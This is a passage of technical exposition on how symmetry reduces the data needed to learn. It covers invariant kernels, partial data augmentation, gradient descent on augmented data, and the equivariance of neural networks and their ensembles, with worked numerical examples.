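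The saving is limited because a linear model has few ways of violating a symmetry, and 19 constraints are enough to rule them all out. A richer model has more. Consider polynomials in the 20 inputs and count the monomials of each degree, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_3^2$ at degree 2, against the independent polynomials that no reordering changes:

| Degree | Monomials | Invariant polynomials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
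| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 210 | 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 1,540 | 3 | 513 |
| 10 | 20,030,010 | 42 | about 477,000 |

The ratio rises towards $20!$ but is still far below it at degree 10. A learner gets the full factor only if it has enough data for very high-degree polynomials to matter.

### Kernel methods

Kernel ridge regression makes this precise for non-linear functions. It predicts with a weighted sum, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x_i, x)$, where the kernel $K$ measures how similar $x$ is to each training input $x_i$. It also penalises functions that vary too sharply. The method is equivalent to ridge regression on a long, often infinite list of features of $x$, and very wide neural networks behave like kernel ridge regression under some training conditions. Averaging $K(gx, x')$ over $g$ gives an invariant kernel, which keeps only the invariant features.

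Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, studied inputs uniform on a sphere and targets invariant to a group $G$ of permutations, with the dimension $d$ fixed and the sample size $n$ growing. Their upper bound on the invariant kernel's error with $n$ examples matches the ordinary kernel's bound with $n/\nu$ examples. Here $\nu$ is the largest fraction of functions that are invariant at any single degree above a cutoff. As $n$ grows, the cutoff rises and $\nu$ falls towards $1/|G|$.

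How quickly the saving approaches the factor $|G|$ depends on the group. For cyclic shifts of the inputs, the fraction converges quickly when $d$ is large, because every shift except the identity moves all the coordinates. It converges slowly if the group contains permutations that move only two coordinates. In one experiment with 12-dimensional inputs, Bietti and colleagues allowed independent shifts within blocks of coordinates. Blocks of two give 64 transformations and blocks of six give 36, but the larger group's advantage appeared only at larger sample sizes.

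Even the full factor of $|G|$ may improve accuracy only slightly. For targets that are only Lipschitz (their slope is bounded), the error falls as $(|G|\,n)^{-2/(d+1)}$. With $d = 20$, halving the error takes about 1,450 times as much data, and gaining the full factor from a group of 20 shifts cuts the error by only a quarter. Bietti and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in general, so symmetry removes little of the difficulty of learning rough functions in many dimensions.

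*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies the case where the dimension $d$ grows with the sample size. With many more than $d^\ell$ examples but many fewer than $d^{\ell+1}$, an ordinary kernel learns the part of the target of degree up to $\ell$ and almost nothing of higher degree. An invariant kernel learns the same part with about $d^{\ell-\alpha}$ examples, where $d^\alpha$ is the factor by which the symmetry reduces the number of polynomials of each degree. The theorems cover groups with $\alpha \le 1$.

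For cyclic shifts of $d$ pixels, $\alpha = 1$, so the symmetry reduces the required sample size by a factor of $d$, which equals $|G|$. In simulations with $d = 30$, the ordinary kernel needed on the order of $d$, $d^2$ and $d^3$ samples to fit shift-invariant polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3, and the invariant kernel needed fewer by a factor of $d$ in each case. For continuous shifts of a signal with $d$ frequency components, the group is infinite, but the saving is still a factor of $d$.

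On real images, a symmetry saves less data than the pixel count suggests, because a few low frequencies account for most of the variation. Mei and colleagues shifted handwritten digits cyclically by random amounts, a group of 784 transformations, and kept only the strongest frequencies. The invariant kernel reached the same error with far fewer examples. The estimated saving at first grew in proportion to the number of frequencies kept, then levelled off.

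### Averaging and augmentation in kernel regression

Training with an ordinary kernel on fully augmented data gives exactly the same predictions as using the invariant kernel. Mei and colleagues take this result from earlier work. The algebra is essentially the same as in the linear case, applied to the kernel's features. Augmentation takes more computation, since 1,000 digits with 784 shifts each become 784,000 training inputs, and the matrix of similarities between inputs has about 615,000 times as many entries.

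Output averaging, which cut the risk from 0.69 to 0.17 in the weather example, gives almost no improvement in this high-dimensional setting. In the weather example, the error is noise spread over all 20 directions, and averaging removes it from 15 of them. In the setting of Mei and colleagues, the error is mostly the high-degree part of the target, which the ordinary kernel hasn't learned. Its predictions for that part are close to zero, so their average is too. Symmetric training can learn the next-degree part of the target from the same data.

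### Continuous groups lower the dimension

For an infinite group, "a factor of $|G|$" makes no sense as a finite saving. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, replace it with the geometry of the quotient space $M/G$, which has one point for each orbit of the input space $M$. They consider a smooth, bounded space $M$ without edges, and an invariant target with square-integrable derivatives up to order $s$. The best achievable excess risk is proportional to

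$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d_q/2)},$$

where $d_q$ is the dimension of the quotient space. The formula requires $s > d_q/2$. They prove that kernel regression with an invariant kernel attains this rate and that no estimator can beat it, up to constants, for the hardest target in the class.

A finite group does not change the dimension but divides the volume by $|G|$, as long as every transformation except the identity moves some inputs. Then $n$ examples are as useful with the symmetry built in as $n|G|$ examples without it. The factor is $m^2$ for cyclic shifts of images with $m \times m$ pixels, and $m!$ for unordered sets of $m$ items.

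A continuous group can lower the dimension itself. Suppose inputs are points on a globe, and the target depends only on latitude. Rotation about the axis moves each point around its circle of latitude, so the quotient is a line from pole to pole, and the dimension drops from 2 to 1. With $s = 2$, the excess risk falls as $n^{-2/3}$ without the symmetry and $n^{-4/5}$ with it. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 31,600 examples without the symmetry and 5,600 with it, a factor of 5.6. At an error of 0.000001, the factor is 32.

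Klintebäck and colleagues use polynomials to fit an energy function for three particles on a circle. The energy doesn't change when all three particles rotate together. Each feature is a wave labelled by three integers, one per particle, and is invariant exactly when the integers add up to zero. There are 129 features up to degree 4, of which 19 are invariant, and 1,561 up to degree 10, of which 91 are invariant. The total grows like the cube of the degree and the invariant count like its square, so the ratio of total to invariant features keeps rising, from 6.8 at degree 4 to 17 at degree 10.

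In many practical problems, symmetry barely reduces the dimension. For a cloud of 1,000 points in space, rotations and shifts remove only 6 of 3,000 dimensions by Tahmasebi and Jegelka's count. The smoothness condition would then require more than 1,497 derivatives. Most of the saving in the formula comes from the freedom to reorder the points, which contributes a factor of $1{,}000!$, but realising that saving would take an impractically large sample.

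### Bounds that show no saving

Some general bounds don't capture the saving. Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, bound the Rademacher complexity of invariant models with outputs between $-B$ and $B$ by $24B\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the smallest number of training examples from which the transformations can regenerate all $n$. No two images in standard CIFAR-10 are rotations of one another, so for rotations $N = n$ and the bound is useless. This is a weakness of the bound, because the weather example also has no two inputs that are rotated copies, yet the symmetry there saves a factor of nearly four. Zhu and colleagues get a more informative bound by also limiting how sharply the model can respond to small changes in its input, so that images that nearly match after a transformation count too.

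*Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) has a similar gap for shallow neural networks. It proves that building in the symmetry does not increase the Rademacher complexity bound on a given sample, but notes that a reduction depending on $|G|$ would need further assumptions about the input distribution. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) instead derives its bound for invariant models geometrically, by treating each model as a function on the quotient space with the same limit on its sensitivity, so it doesn't require a kernel.

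### Statistical savings and computing costs

Much of the other work from 2025 and 2026 is about how much computation the saving requires. Averaging over all $20!$ orderings of 20 inputs is infeasible. *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives an algorithm whose output is exactly invariant and whose running time depends on the group only through $\log^3|G|$. For the $20!$ orderings, $|G|$ is about $2.4\times10^{18}$ and $\log^3|G|$ is about 76,000. However, the guaranteed error has the same rate as kernel regression without any symmetry, so the theorem doesn't prove any saving in data. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) extends this work to infinite groups, where the running time cannot depend on the number of transformations.

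*Invariant Kernels* (2025) raised the question of whether a learner can get the full statistical gain for general groups without averaging over every transformation. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) partly answer it in *Data Augmentation* by showing that a random sample of the transformations is enough for a class of regression methods closely related to least squares. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tests the factor $|G|$ directly in experiments with neural networks, tracking how the number of examples needed changes with the size of the group.

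## Augmenting with only some of the transformations

Augmenting with every transformation often takes too much computation, so in practice people use a sample of them. How large the sample must be depends on how the extra copies affect the fitted model. When the symmetry is exact, they mainly lower the model's variance.

### Less variance, more bias

Let $L(x)$ be the loss on an example at fixed weights and $\bar L(x)$ its orbit average, and suppose, as Chen and colleagues do at first, that the data distribution is exactly symmetric. Drawing an example then amounts to drawing an orbit and picking a random member of it, so the variance splits into a part between orbits and a part within them:

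$$\mathrm{Var}\,L(x) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar L(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,L(gx)\big].$$

Averaging over orbits keeps the mean and removes the variance within each orbit. The same holds for the gradient of the loss, or any other function of the data. If the loss barely changes along an orbit, averaging removes little variance.

In large samples, augmentation improves the fitted weights by an amount that depends on how much the loss gradient varies along each orbit. Full augmentation and the constraint gave the same answer in the linear regression on weather maps, but Chen and colleagues show that in other cases an augmented maximum-likelihood estimate can have a larger variance than the constrained one.

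If the data are only roughly symmetric, averaging also shifts the mean, which adds bias. Chen and colleagues bound this bias using a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the distribution of $x$ into that of $gx$. More data reduces the variance but not the bias.

The four weather stations show how this affects the choice of group. Suppose we want the mean temperature at the eastern station from $n$ maps. Every station has variance 4, every pair of stations has correlation 0.2, and the true means are 12.0 degrees in the east, 11.8 in the west, 11.6 in the south and 11.4 in the north. Least squares on the original maps averages the eastern readings and has an expected squared error of $4/n$. Adding half-turned copies brings in the western readings, which lowers the variance to $2.4/n$ and adds a bias of 0.1 degrees. Using all four rotations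 lowers the variance to $1.6/n$ but raises the bias to 0.3 degrees. The expected squared errors are:

| Maps | No augmentation | Half-turns only | All four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.106 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.092 |

The best group of transformations to augment with gets smaller as the data grow, and with 1,000 maps it is best not to augment at all. In a small image experiment, Chen and colleagues found that random flips and crops helped a standard network more when it trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images than when it trained on all of them. Wang, Walters and Yu later extended this analysis to forecasting.

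### How many copies recover the saving

When the symmetry is exact, the only question is how many transformations to sample. Tahmasebi and colleagues answer it for a simple class of estimators. They start with a space of functions of dimension $r$, such as all polynomials up to some degree on a sphere. The space must be closed under the group, meaning that transforming the input of any function in the space gives another function in the space. The invariant functions in this space form a subspace of dimension $r_{\text{inv}}$.

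The estimator uses basis functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_r$ that are orthonormal under the input distribution, meaning that the average of $\phi_j(x)\phi_k(x)$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The best coefficient for $\phi_j$ is then the expected value of $y\,\phi_j(x)$, and the projection estimator uses the sample mean in its place:

$$\hat\beta_j = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\phi_j(x_i).$$

This formula is linear in the data, so pooling two datasets of equal size gives the average of their separate estimates. Training on copies made with the transformations in $S$ therefore gives the same function as training on the original data and averaging the fitted function over $S$.

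Split the fitted function into its invariant part and a remainder $u$. Averaging over $S$ doesn't touch the invariant part, which has $r_{\text{inv}}$ coefficients, each with a squared error of order $1/n$. The remainder is pure noise, because the target is invariant, and its squared size is of order $r/n$. Write $T_g u$ for $u$ after the transformation $g$. For a random $g$, $T_g u$ has the same size as $u$ and averages to zero. In the square of an average over independent draws $g_1,\dots,g_{|S|}$, all the cross terms therefore vanish in expectation:

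$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}T_{g_i}u\Big\|^2 = \frac{\|u\|^2}{|S|}.$$

Adding the two contributions gives an expected squared error of order

$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n|S|}.$$

Tahmasebi and colleagues prove this bound and show that, for randomly drawn $S$, it is the best possible up to constant factors.

For example, suppose $r = 1{,}000$, $r_{\text{inv}} = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$. Ignoring constants, the error without augmentation is $r/n = 0.1$.

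| Transformations used | $r_{\text{inv}}/n$ | $r/(n\lvert S\rvert)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Full group | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

One random transformation brings no benefit, because it transforms the whole dataset in the same way. The total of 0.101 is slightly above 0.1 only because the bound counts the invariant directions twice. Ten transformations remove almost nine-tenths of the error, and 100 bring it within a factor of two of the error with full augmentation. Without augmentation, the learner would need 500,000 examples to reach an error of 0.002.

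The two terms are equal when

$$|S| \approx \frac{r}{r_{\text{inv}}},$$

which is 100 here. Below this threshold, each extra transformation is worth about as much as another full set of $n$ real examples. Above it, extra copies are mostly redundant.

For fixed $r$ and $r_{\text{inv}}$, the threshold does not depend on the size of the group, so it would still be 100 for a group with a million elements or an infinite one. For reorderings of 20 inputs, the earlier ratios of monomials to invariant polynomials also serve as thresholds, so the number of copies needed rises from 20 for linear functions to about 477,000 for polynomials of degree 10. A richer class of functions gains more from the symmetry but needs more copies to get that gain.

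For a small group, the threshold can exceed $|G|$. For example, constants and linear functions of 20 inputs have $r = 21$, and $r_{\text{inv}} = 1$ under the symmetry that flips all the signs at once. This group has only two elements, so it's better to use both than to sample 21 times.

These results assume that the inputs have a uniform distribution that the group leaves unchanged, and that the estimator is linear in the data. Trained neural networks don't meet the second condition. The theorem doesn't cover least squares either, because least squares inverts the sample covariance matrix of the features, which augmentation also changes. The projection estimator uses the known input distribution instead of that matrix. The constant in its error bound includes the square of the target's largest value as well as the noise variance, so the bound doesn't vanish even when the labels have no noise.

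A target outside the chosen space adds an approximation error. Enlarging the space reduces that error but increases $r$, which requires more copies.

### The price of reusing one set

The error formula is an average over random draws of $S$, and a particular draw can have a much larger error on some functions. Suppose that for the four weather stations we draw the rotations by 0 and 180 degrees. Averaging over these two removes the coefficient pattern $(1,0,-1,0)$, because the half-turn reverses its signs. But the half-turn doesn't change the pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$, so averaging leaves it intact. These patterns are symmetry modes, which are analogous to the frequencies in a Fourier series. Averaging over the full group removes every mode except the invariant one.

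Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that one random set can still serve many problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw, the same $S$ works for all invariant targets up to a given size, even if an adversary picks the target after seeing $S$. The price is a logarithm in the second term:

$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r\,\log\!\big(\min\{r,|G|\}/\delta\big)}{n|S|}.$$

In the example with $r = 1{,}000$, the factor is $\log 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$ if the group has at least 1,000 elements and $\delta = 0.05$, so reusing one set takes about 990 transformations instead of 100. The logarithm arises because $S$ must nearly cancel all the modes at once.

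For some groups, this logarithm is unavoidable. For example, flipping the signs of any subset of three inputs gives a group of eight transformations. If we sample only the one that flips inputs 1 and 2 and the one that flips inputs 2 and 3, both leave the product $x_1x_2x_3$ unchanged. Averaging over them therefore doesn't reduce the product at all, even though flipping one input reverses its sign. With $d$ inputs, any sample of fewer than $d$ transformations leaves some product of inputs unchanged. The group has $2^d$ elements, so the sample needs at least $d = \log_2|G|$ of them.

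### Exact invariance can require the whole group

For the weather stations, adding the quarter-turn to the rotations by 0 and 180 degrees still leaves a third of the pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$. Only an equal average over all four rotations cancels every non-invariant mode. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove more generally that, for a finite group $G$, if the function space contains every symmetry mode, averaging over $S$ gives exact invariance only when $S$ contains each element of $G$ equally often. For reorderings of 20 inputs, polynomials of degree up to 190 on a sphere already contain every mode.

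Exact invariance can require far fewer transformations when the function space is smaller. For example, averaging a linear function of 20 inputs over the 20 cyclic shifts makes all its coefficients equal, so the averaged function is invariant under all $20!$ reorderings.

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, define the averaging complexity of a function space as the smallest number of transformed copies, combined with fixed weights, that makes every function in the space symmetric. Exact symmetry costs $|G|$ copies once the space includes polynomial features of high enough degree. For approximate symmetry, they measure the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and $f(gx)$, and ask how many copies reduce it to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value. About

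$$\frac{8}{3}\cdot\frac{\log|G|}{\varepsilon}$$

copies are enough for the average over $g$, and four times as many are enough for every $g$ separately. The guarantee for every $g$ is more useful when all the test inputs arrive in one unfamiliar orientation.

For the $20!$ reorderings, $\log|G|$ is about 42, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes about 1,100 copies for the average and 4,500 for every reordering. Exact symmetry can take $2.4\times10^{18}$ copies. Because $\varepsilon$ applies to the squared difference, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ still leaves a typical difference of about 32% of the original. Reducing that to 10% takes ten times as many copies.

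The logarithm helps only when the group is large. For 100 rotations and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 123 copies, more than the whole group. Tahmasebi and Weber illustrate their result with a lopsided function that looks nearly round after averaging over five of 100 rotations. For any one function, five random copies leave a fifth of the squared asymmetry on average, but the formula gives enough copies for every function in the space at once.

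### An information-theoretic bound and the group diameter

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, drop the assumption of symmetric data and allow any learning algorithm. They bound the generalisation gap, here the expected difference between a model's risk on the original distribution $P$ and its loss on the augmented training set. Let $P_G$ be the distribution of randomly transformed examples, $D$ the training set, $W$ the trained weights and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, their bound implies

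$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac12\left(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_G)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(D;W)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W\mid x)}{|S|}}\right).$$

The KL divergence measures how far augmentation moves the data distribution. The term with $I(D;W)$ grows with the information the weights contain about the training examples when the algorithm minimises the orbit-averaged loss. The last term grows with the information the weights contain about the sampled transformations, and it disappears under full augmentation because no transformations are sampled.

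The KL term can be large enough to make the bound useless. If every training map shows a westerly wind and augmentation uses all four quarter-turns, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_G) = \log 4$ and the term contributes 0.83, however many examples or augmented copies there are. The term is zero if the test maps come in all four orientations equally often.

For a finite group, Bouyahia and colleagues replace the last square root with $\sqrt{2\log|G|/|S|}$, which would mean that the number of copies needed grows with $\log|G|$. This step is wrong because $\log|G|$ limits the information in one random transformation, and $|S|$ independent draws can carry $|S|\log|G|$, in which case the term does not shrink as $|S|$ grows. The information that the sample shares with the weights also cannot exceed what the weights can hold, which is at most $\log M$ for $M$ possible models. Using this limit gives a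 correct term, $\sqrt{2\log M/|S|}$, which does shrink. But for a network with a million 32-bit weights, its contribution to the gap falls below 1 only after about 11 million copies per example.

To describe the strength of an augmentation rather than the number of transformations, Bouyahia and colleagues define the group diameter

$$\Delta_G = \sup_x\,\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{dist}(x, gx),$$

the average distance that a random transformation moves an input, for the input that moves furthest on average. For points within distance 1 of the centre of a map, the four quarter-turns move a point on the edge by 0, 1.41, 2 and 1.41, so the diameter is 1.21. Random rotations of up to 10 degrees either way give only 0.09.

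If the data density is smooth along orbits and the density of the transformed data stays above some positive level, the KL divergence is at most proportional to $\Delta_G$. Bouyahia and colleagues conclude that mild augmentation keeps the data realistic but regularises little, while strong augmentation makes the model less dependent on individual examples but shifts the distribution more. Their mathematics supports the claim about distribution shift better than the claim about regularisation, because they give no formula linking the diameter to $I(D;W)$. For finite groups, their bound on the information about transformations also divides by the smallest joint probability of a transformation and a model, which can be extremely small.

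They tested the bound on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, with increasingly strong random rotations and shifts. The bound rose with augmentation strength and followed the measured gap. The KL term dominated, while the information terms barely changed. The experiments therefore mainly confirm that strong augmentation moves the data away from the test distribution, and offer little evidence about regularisation or the number of copies.

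### Reusing a fixed set in gradient descent

Augmented training usually draws new transformations at every step. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, study drawing one random set $S$ before training and reusing it throughout. They aim to find weights at which the gradient of the fully augmented loss has length at most $\varepsilon$. This is a standard target for non-convex losses, where gradient descent may not find the lowest point.

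Every step of training with a fixed set depends on $S$, so it isn't enough for $S$ to give an accurate gradient at weights chosen in advance. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gradient on $S$ differs from the full gradient by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{8}{3|S|}\log\frac{2|G|}{\delta}}$$

at all allowed weights simultaneously. The proof uses the same cancellation of symmetry modes as the result on reusable sets. It also requires the loss gradient to be a smooth enough function of the input, and the constant $C$ measures how smooth. The condition holds for many models with fixed features or kernels and bounded weights, but the theorem gives no value of $C$ for a deep network. Unlike the error bounds for projection estimators, the result doesn't need symmetric inputs. It concerns the training loss only, and doesn't bound the risk on new data.

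The fixed set needs on the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$ transformations, while the standard analysis of training with fresh draws requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. For the $20!$ reorderings and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, this means about 4,200 transformations instead of 10,000. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about 420,000 instead of 100 million.

These figures count distinct transformations, but the fixed set requires more gradient computations than fresh sampling. Training with the fixed set takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps and uses all of $S$ at each one, so it computes about $\log|G|/\varepsilon^4$ gradients per example, while fresh sampling computes about $1/\varepsilon^4$. The fixed set is therefore attractive when transformations are hard to obtain, for instance when someone first has to discover the symmetries of the data. A random rotation or reordering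 takes almost no computation to generate, so using fewer of them has little practical benefit.

Tahmasebi and Weber tested the method on a task small enough that they could compute the full average. The model had to learn the sum of six numbers, which is the same for all 720 orderings, from training inputs sorted in increasing order. Without augmentation, a model can fit the sorted inputs and still fail on other orderings. The researchers trained a kernel-based model with a non-convex loss on 128 examples for 500 steps of gradient descent, and repeated the experiment ten times.

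Increasing the number of fixed permutations from 4 to 16 reduced the test error substantially, and a further increase to 64 reduced it less. With 64 permutations, the test error closely followed that of full augmentation and of training with a fresh permutation at each step. The theorem does not predict such a low error, because for $|S| = 64$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the square root in its bound is 0.65, not far below the value of 1 that holds for any set. Fresh sampling reached a low test error even though its gradient on the full loss kept fluctuating. It used 500 permutations, while training on the fixed set used only 64 but needed 64 times as many gradient computations.

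## Neural networks trained on augmented data

In linear and kernel regression, training on every transformed copy of the data gives the same predictor as building in the symmetry. This equivalence does not hold for neural networks in general, because a network's predictions depend non-linearly on its weights, and the weights that gradient descent reaches depend on their initial values. Whether augmentation makes an ordinary network equivariant therefore depends on how training changes the weights.

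### An equivariant network gains nothing

When $G$ leaves the loss unchanged, an equivariant network has the same loss on a transformed example as on the original, whatever its free weights $\theta$ are. The two losses are therefore the same function of $\theta$ and have the same gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(gx), gy) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

In a network equivariant to quarter turns, a training step on a rotated map changes the weights exactly as a step on the original would, and a batch with all four rotations gives the same step as the original alone. Augmentation therefore adds only computation, as Wang and colleagues concluded.

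An invariant layer has the same gradient on an input and its rotated copy because its weights are shared. Suppose the layer multiplies the sum of four temperatures by one shared weight $a = 0.5$. For the readings $(3,1,0,0)$ it predicts 2. If the right answer is 1, the squared error has derivative $2\cdot(2-1)\cdot 4 = 8$ with respect to $a$. Rotating the readings a quarter turn gives $(0,3,1,0)$, which has the same sum, so the derivative is again 8. An unconstrained layer with four separate weights, all equal to 0.5, makes the same predictions, but its gradient is $(6,2,0,0)$ on the original readings and $(0,6,2,0)$ on the rotated ones.

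A network built for quarter-turns can still learn something from copies turned by 20 degrees, which lie outside its group.

### Symmetric weights stay symmetric

The gradient of the unconstrained layer, averaged over all four copies, is $(2,2,2,2)$. A step of fully augmented training changes the four weights by the same amount, so they stay equal even without a constraint. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) proves that the same happens in deep networks.

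Their proof lets $g$ act on the weights as well as on the data. It replaces each layer's matrix $W$ with $P_{\text{out}}WP_{\text{in}}^{-1}$, where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the matrices by which $g$ moves that layer's inputs and outputs. If the nonlinear functions between the layers are equivariant, the $P$ matrices cancel from one layer to the next, which leaves

$$f_{g\theta}(gx) = g f_\theta(x).$$

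Transforming the weights and the input together only transforms the output. Weights with $g\theta = \theta$ for every $g$ therefore give an equivariant network.

Let $L(\theta)$ be the ordinary training loss. By the identity above, the loss of $f_\theta$ on the copy $(gx, gy)$ equals the loss of $f_{g^{-1}\theta}$ on the original, so the orbit-averaged loss is

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} L(g\theta).$$

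This function has the same value at $\theta$ and at $h\theta$ for every $h$ in $G$. For a group with two elements, it is like a symmetric landscape with the equivariant weights on the mirror line. At a point on that line, the ground cannot slope to one side, because it would have to slope equally to the other. The steepest way down therefore runs along the line, so gradient descent that starts with equivariant weights keeps them equivariant.

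The result requires full augmentation and two conditions on the architecture. First, transforming the weights must give weights that the architecture allows, though a slightly weaker version of this condition is enough. For image networks and quarter-turns, square and cross-shaped filters satisfy the condition because turning them doesn't change their shape, but lopsided filters don't satisfy it. Second, the mapping from the network's trainable parameters to its weights must not stretch some directions in weight space more than others.

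### A disturbance can grow

Even if augmented training keeps an equivariant network equivariant, it may not restore equivariance after the weights are perturbed. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that, among equivariant networks, augmented training and training constrained to be equivariant have the same stationary points. But a stationary point that is stable for the constrained network can be unstable for the augmented one.

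They construct an example, and its smallest version has two inputs that we may swap without changing the label. The network outputs $e^{\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2}$. The training points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have label $-1$, while $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have label $+1$. The data already contain their swapped copies, so augmentation changes nothing. With the loss $-y f(x)$, the average over the four points is

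$$\sinh\lambda_1\,\sinh\lambda_2.$$

An invariant network has $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, and its loss $\sinh^2\lambda_1$ is lowest at zero. Raising $\lambda_1$ and lowering $\lambda_2$ from zero by the same amount makes the loss negative, for example $-1.38$ at $(1,-1)$. Training that starts exactly at $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$ settles at zero, but even a tiny disturbance makes it move away from the symmetric weights. Unlike any practical loss, this one can fall without limit, so the example shows that instability is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

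Random sampling constantly causes such disturbances. In the layer with four weights of 0.5, one step on the original example alone, at a learning rate of 0.01, changes the weights to $(0.44, 0.48, 0.5, 0.5)$.

Nordenfors and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. They trained rotation-invariant networks for 250 passes over the data, then removed the constraint and continued training on augmented data. In networks that met the conditions, the weights were about $10^{-7}$ from the equivariant ones after 50 further passes of gradient descent on the whole training set. With random batches of 25 or 100 images, the distance settled at around $10^{-3}$. With batches of one image, the weights drifted far away.

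Ordinary training doesn't start on the line, because the initial weights are random. For the temperature maps of the form $(p,q,p,q)$, plain gradient descent left the differences $w_1-w_3$ and $w_2-w_4$ at their random starting values. A penalty on the squared weights would shrink both differences to zero, making the layer equivariant on every map. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, prove that augmentation together with regularisation can also make trained networks equivariant.

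### The average of many networks

The picture changes if we train many networks from different random weights and average their predictions, a method known as a deep ensemble. Suppose that, after training, $\theta$ and $g\theta$ are equally likely for every $g$. The mean prediction then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,f_\theta(gx) = \mathbb{E}\,g f_{g^{-1}\theta}(x) = g\,\mathbb{E}\,f_\theta(x),$$

so it is exactly equivariant, even if no single network is.

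In the swap example, training from small random weights sends about half of the networks towards $(t,-t)$ and the other half towards $(-t,t)$. Their outputs are about $e^{t(x_1-x_2)}$ and $e^{-t(x_1-x_2)}$. Each output changes when we swap the inputs, but their average, $\cosh(t(x_1-x_2))$, stays the same. With $t=1$, the average equals 1 on the points labelled $-1$ and 3.76 on the points labelled $+1$, so it also separates the classes, which no invariant network of this form can do.

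*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is equivariant when trained on every transformation in a finite group. The ensemble is equivariant throughout training, including at the start, and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. This last property matters most under distribution shift, because a single augmented network has no such guarantee.

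Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the assumption of infinite width. Their theorem covers compact groups such as all rotations of the plane, and training on small batches with a fresh random transformation for each example. It has two conditions on top of equivariant nonlinearities and an invariant loss:

- The distribution of the initial weights must be symmetric. Independent Gaussian weights normally meet this condition, because the group only reorders or rotates them.
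- The set of weights that the architecture allows must be closed under the group, as with the square and cross-shaped filters.

Given both, each training step treats $\theta$ and $g\theta$ alike, so a symmetric cloud of weights stays symmetric.

The theorems are about an average over infinitely many networks. For very wide networks, Gerken and Kessel bound how many are needed for a finite average to be close to the infinite one. If the individual networks' predictions have variance 1, 485 networks are enough to come within 0.1 of the infinite average with 95% probability.

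Smaller ensembles can still be nearly invariant. Gerken and Kessel trained image classifiers on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits, which the networks had never seen. They counted how many rotated copies of each digit got the same predicted class as the upright one:

| Model | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One augmented network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
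| Average of 100 augmented networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Equivariant network | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

The equivariant network falls short of 8 and 16 because rotating a pixel image by less than 90 degrees requires interpolation. In both cases, the ensemble matches it within the uncertainty. When individual networks predicted the energy of a $5\times5$ grid of magnetic spins, their predictions on unfamiliar inputs varied over the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. For large ensembles of wide networks, the variation was 0.8%.

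Breaking the theory's conditions made predictions only modestly less consistent under rotation in Nordenfors and Flinth's experiments. They trained ensembles of 1,000 small networks on digits augmented with quarter-turns and tested them on photographs of objects and animals. On average, ensembles with symmetric filters gave the same class to 3.89 of an image's four rotated copies, compared with 3.66 for ensembles with asymmetric filters. The theory does not explain why agreement is so high with asymmetric filters.

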